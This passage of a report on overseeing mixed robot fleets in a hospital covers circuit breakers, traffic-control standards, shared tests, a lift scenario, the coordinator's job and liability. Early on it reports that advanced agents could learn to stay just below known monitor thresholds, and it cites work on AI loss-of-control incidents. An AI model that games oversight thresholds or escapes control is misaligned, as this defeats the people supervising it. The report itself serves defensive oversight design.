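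The closest proposal to automatic monitors with a human commander concerns markets in which AI agents trade with each other. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes tiered circuit breakers. Software would monitor for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. It would first slow down a few agents or raise their costs, and in the worst case pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The paper also calls for several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene, possibly staffed by certified professionals. A human commander who takes over when a breaker trips would combine the automatic breakers with this human oversight.

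This design addresses the objection that people are too slow, because the commander does the slow work beforehand, by agreeing limits with the owners, and afterwards, by deciding when to restart. Some evidence supports agreed limits. E-Mini prices began to recover after the automatic five-second pause in 2010, and a fixed cap eliminated rule-breaking in Alqithami's simulations. Evidence from mixed fleets of robots is missing. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests slowing or narrowing automatic decisions until people can keep up. A hospital can slow its robots near a lift with little disruption, but a trading firm that slows down alone will lose business to faster rivals.

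Owners and designers also have to decide whether to publish the limits. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the exact triggers, because advanced agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold. Delivery robots with fixed rules cannot learn to do this, and their owners need to know the limits to respect them.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies circuit breakers to much more serious events, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. For accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for human oversight, he recommends automatic breakers for single facilities, countries and groups of countries. He argues that breakers require little political effort and that organisations can install them now. This is plausible for a single facility, but at the international level several governments would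 have to agree in advance to shut down systems or disconnect infrastructure together. The paper does not test its framework.

### Traffic control for robots from several makers

A coordinator would have little time for anything else if every meeting in a corridor needed a human decision. Software can settle most of them. Open Robotics' *A Common Language for Robot Interoperability* (2021) describes one such system, the Open Robotics Middleware Framework (Open-RMF), as free software that coordinates several fleets and connects them with lifts and doors. Each fleet can keep its own manager, and all fleets share a schedule of where their robots intend to be and when. RoMi-H uses this approach, and Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* (2021), a set of slides, explains how the fleets resolve a conflict:

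1. Each fleet proposes the route it would prefer.
2. Each fleet answers the others' proposals with a route that makes room for them and that its own robot can follow.
3. Each fleet then responds to every combination of the others' routes.
4. A program acting as a neutral judge adds up the delays for each set of routes, possibly giving important tasks more weight, and picks the set with the lowest total.

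Suppose a medicine robot and a meal robot meet in a corridor with room for only one. Either the medicine robot waits for 40 seconds, or the meal robot backs out and loses 60. If their delays are weighted equally, the medicine robot waits. If a second's delay to medicine counts three times as much, its wait counts as 120 seconds and the meal robot backs out instead. Changi's specification puts an urgent medicine delivery ahead of a drinks delivery, which few people would dispute, but owners may disagree about closer cases, so a coordinator should set the weights.

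ROSCon's *The State of Open-RMF* (2024), a talk at a conference for robot developers, lists further tools. Developers can mark a cluster of lanes so that only one robot may enter at a time. A robot can reserve a loading point while others wait in a parking space. Staff can take a robot out of service and reassign its tasks to suitable robots in the same fleet. In 2024, Open-RMF suited hospitals, hotels and airports but not dense warehouses. Users complained that special situations were hard to handle, and a human coordinator would probably spend much of the day on them.

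VDA 5050, an interface from the German automotive and mechanical engineering industry associations (VDA and VDMA), is more centralised, with a single control system directing robots from different makers. Version 3.0, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), lets a site define *release zones*. A robot must request permission before entering one, and it stays out if no answer arrives in time. If the corridor with the two incompatible robots were a release zone for one robot at a time, they could not block each other inside it, whichever side each kept to. At 20 seconds per crossing, up to 180 robots an hour could pass, which is plenty for a hospital.

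Permission to be in a release zone can expire, and the control system can revoke it. Until a robot confirms the revocation, the control system must treat the old permission as still valid. A coordinator's screen should likewise distinguish a robot that has been ordered to leave from one that has left.

VDA 5050 leaves out safety requirements, the logic for resolving deadlocks, and the division of responsibilities between operators, integrators and manufacturers. A site could therefore follow the interface without having decided who may stop a robot, so that decision belongs in the agreement between the owners.

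### Shared tests, reports and measures

Such an agreement could also include several remedies that Reid and colleagues recommend for software agents of different organisations. One is mandatory joint testing in an environment where all the participants' agents can interact. Changi General Hospital already requires something similar for robots. Before a new device joins the system, a simulation must show that it performs adequately and responds correctly to commands. Developers also run simulated tasks twice a day, including traffic conflicts in a crowded hallway. But such a simulation would reveal incompatible yielding rules only if it included each supplier's actual yielding software.

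Participants would also report incidents to each other, because a failure that appears in one owner's system may have started in another's. They would agree on what important terms mean. For example, a "stopped" robot could have its brakes on or merely be waiting for a gap. Each owner would sign its own part of a shared log. A signature commits the owner to its version of events but does not prove that version true, so the agreement would also name someone to settle disputes. Reid and colleagues suggest a joint response plan for data leaks, and a hospital could extend this idea to blocked lifts.

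Owners may object to giving competitors their data. Open-RMF's developers met this difficulty early. Brian Gerkey of Open Robotics recalled in Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs* that robot makers provided very little information, because of either technical limits or unwillingness. The developers therefore asked makers only to report their robots' locations regularly.

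Positions alone can reveal a good deal if somebody counts the right things. Suppose a hospital has three fleets and its monitoring software counts how often robots of different fleets meet, and how often they then block each other for more than 30 seconds. These are invented totals for one month:

| Fleets that met | Meetings | Long blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and meals | 400 | 4 |
| Medicines and cleaning | 300 | 3 |
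| Meals and cleaning | 200 | 60 |

In the combined counts, 30 per cent of meetings between meal and cleaning robots end in a long block, compared with 1 per cent for the other pairs. Neither owner could find this pattern from its records alone. The coordinator can order a joint test of the two fleets without seeing anyone's software or customer records.

Open-RMF's history suggests that fleets can start to share a building with little data. It is less certain that aggregate counts would detect most harmful patterns, and Lee's pricing experiments showed that one badly chosen measure can mislead. Supervisors who receive less data also have less control. Under Changi's specification, if a fleet reports its locations and goals but cannot accept a pause command, staff must keep it apart from other fleets through manual scheduling or constant intervention. On a public street, perhaps nobody has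 the power to demand even position data.

### Three fleets and one lift

In the same invented hospital, a courier company's robots carry medicines, a caterer's carry meals and a cleaning company's wash the floors. They share the corridors and one large lift, which porters also use for patients in beds. The hospital has adopted Changi's minimum standard, so every robot reports its location and goals and accepts orders to pause and resume. A robot uses the lift in a sequence adapted from Changi's specification:

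1. The robot stops in the lobby, and the central software asks the lift to switch from passenger mode to robot mode.
2. The lift confirms, comes to the robot's floor and holds its doors open.
3. The robot enters and reports that it is inside.
4. The lift goes to the destination floor and holds its doors open, and the robot leaves and reports that it is out.
5. The central software returns the lift to passengers, and the robot resumes its task.

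Suppose each robot trip takes three minutes, so the lift can carry 20 robots an hour if nobody else uses it. Between noon and one o'clock, the caterer plans 12 trips, the courier five and the cleaning company four. No owner's plan uses more than 60 per cent of the lift's time, but the total of 21 trips exceeds its capacity and leaves no time for beds. A coordinator could discover this before the first lunch by adding up the planned trips. Moving the cleaning trips to later in the afternoon would leave the lift free for only nine minutes of that hour. A limit of ten robot trips an hour would keep it free for half the time, but the caterer would have to send larger loads or use other hours.

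A meal robot stops halfway through the lift doors. It cannot report that it is inside, so the lift stays in robot mode. A medicine robot is waiting in the lobby, and a cleaning robot has stopped behind it, across the entrance to a ward. The courier's and the cleaning company's supervisors see robots waiting for a lift, which is routine. After 60 seconds, an alarm sounds because the doors have been open too long. The coordinator blocks new lift requests and sends a porter to pull the meal robot clear, then returns the lift to passengers and asks the caterer to check its robot.

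Three liaison supervisors could have reached the same result, but at least one would have had to realise that the wait was unusual and work out whom to call. Automatic monitors could have raised the alarm and stopped new requests, but they could not have moved the robot out of the doors. A public officer would rarely be in the building, although a fire commander would take charge during a fire. A hospital would therefore probably combine the designs, with a coordinator in the central role.

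Pausing every robot is sometimes the wrong response. When a patient's heart stops, the hospital announces a "Code Blue", and the resuscitation team may need the lift. A general pause would keep any robot already in the lift there. Changi's specification requires robots to leave the lift and go to places chosen in advance. Changi General Hospital's earlier presentation, *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare* (2020), describes the typical emergency behaviour as finding a nearby parking spot. The hospital should therefore require a tested emergency behaviour from every owner, including those whose robots otherwise accept only pause and resume orders.

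### The coordinator's job description

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a general template for describing oversight. The template covers the task, the technology that supports it and the surrounding organisation, including reporting routes and coordination with other teams. The description below adapts the template to the invented hospital, and nobody has tested this adaptation.

| Part of the job | Content |
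|---|---|
| Before operation | Collect each owner's yielding and emergency rules. Agree task priorities, lift limits and a joint response plan. Run joint tests before a new robot or major software update enters service. Test the emergency telephone lines every month. |
| During operation | Watch the shared measures, answer alarms, warn owners about unusual conditions and decide who gives way when the software cannot. |
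| After an incident | Make the area safe, save the records, inform every owner the same day, lead a joint review and agree the conditions for restarting. |
| What the coordinator sees | Each robot's owner, position and goal, and the age of that information. The state of lifts and doors. Queues, and long blocks for each pair of fleets. |
| Allowed without asking | Pause any robot, close a lift or corridor to robots, start the emergency parking behaviour and take a robot out of service. |
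| Only with the owner's consent | Restart a robot that its owner has stopped, open its compartment, or change its route or software. |

If the coordinator and an owner's supervisor give conflicting orders, an order to stop should override an order to go. Only the person who gave the stop order, or their successor on the next shift, should be able to lift it. The emergency parking order needs an exception so that a paused robot can still leave a lift.

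The age of the information depends on how often the robots report. Changi General Hospital requires robots to report their position every second. VDA 5050 requires a status message at certain events and otherwise at least every 30 seconds, during which a robot moving at one metre per second can travel 30 metres. A robot that loses its connection also can't receive new orders, and under VDA 5050 it continues to the last point the control system has released. Near lifts and wards, the system should therefore release only a short stretch of the route at a time.

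Staffing should reflect the worst likely hour. If the coordinator deals with six problems in an ordinary hour and each takes three minutes, the work fills 18 minutes and one person seems enough. But when the lift breaks down at lunchtime and ten robots stop at once, one person needs half an hour to deal with them all, while four people need nine minutes. The hospital can hardly keep three spare coordinators, but it can train porters to move robots and require each owner to have a liaison on call.

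*The CASE Framework* (2026), which deals with software agents in companies, argues that an organisation should calculate the oversight it needs at peak demand and refuse to deploy agents until it can provide it. The argument is based on control theory, not measured results. The calculation also uses the variety of the agents' behaviour, which is hard to count. The number of robots that one failure can stop is a more practical measure. Under this rule, the hospital would admit fewer robots at lunchtime until it had trained enough porters.

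A coordinator needs practice with pairs of fleets as well as single robots. For three fleets, the training could include an exercise for each of the three pairs and another with all three together. The coordinator also needs to know local customs, such as when visitors arrive, which wards move beds before noon, and whether nurses step aside for a robot or expect it to wait. According to VDA (2026), robots that use the new version of its interface can display error messages in local languages. This would help a porter at night, but the porter could not learn from one robot's message how another owner's robot gives way.

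At handover, the outgoing coordinator should list every paused robot (including who stopped it and why), every closed area, and any unusual behaviour since the last shift. The two coordinators could overlap for ten minutes, with only one in command at any time. Changi General Hospital requires systems to keep their messages for at least two weeks. A patient may complain later than that, so the coordinator should copy the relevant records immediately after an incident and have each owner sign its part.

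### Authority and blame

When a hospital appoints a coordinator, it also creates someone who can be blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can misattribute responsibility to a person who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical example in which a chatbot recommends an unsuitable medicine and the nurse who has to check its output takes the blame for missing the error.

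Experiments suggest that the danger is real. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people to judge a crash in which a car suddenly told its driver to take over and the driver failed to. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and about 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not blame the driver less for it. Drivers whose minds had wandered received about as much blame as those who had chosen to read the news.

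More encouragingly, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because they seemed to have less control. Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted blame away from drivers who could not override the car. The public may therefore excuse a coordinator who has no controls but blame one who has a stop button and too little time to use it, in which case the button would leave the coordinator worse off than having none.

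The usual reply to the scapegoat objection is to match authority to blame. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested part of this idea with 274 people supervising a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten critical situations, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Software left some of them with all six possible actions and limited others to four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two, four or six did not differ significantly. A supervisor may therefore need only a few real options to feel responsible.

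This study supports giving the coordinator real powers, but it measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. Beckers and colleagues found that outsiders do not necessarily adjust blame to a person's ability. Sharing oversight complicates responsibility further. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, covers only one person or principal in charge of one or more systems, because its analysis of responsibility does not extend easily to several overseers.

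The owners' agreement should therefore state who is liable for what. The hospital could be liable for the coordinator's orders, and each owner for its robots' failure to obey them. The coordinator would be held personally responsible only for serious faults that the job gave them the information and powers to avoid. If the meal robot ignored a pause order and hit a patient, the caterer would be liable. If the coordinator had seen the lift alarm and done nothing for ten minutes without a good reason, the hospital would be liable for the delay and could discipline the coordinator. The agreement cannot remove a patient's legal rights or stop newspapers from blaming the coordinator, but the saved records would show what the coordinator could see and do at the time.
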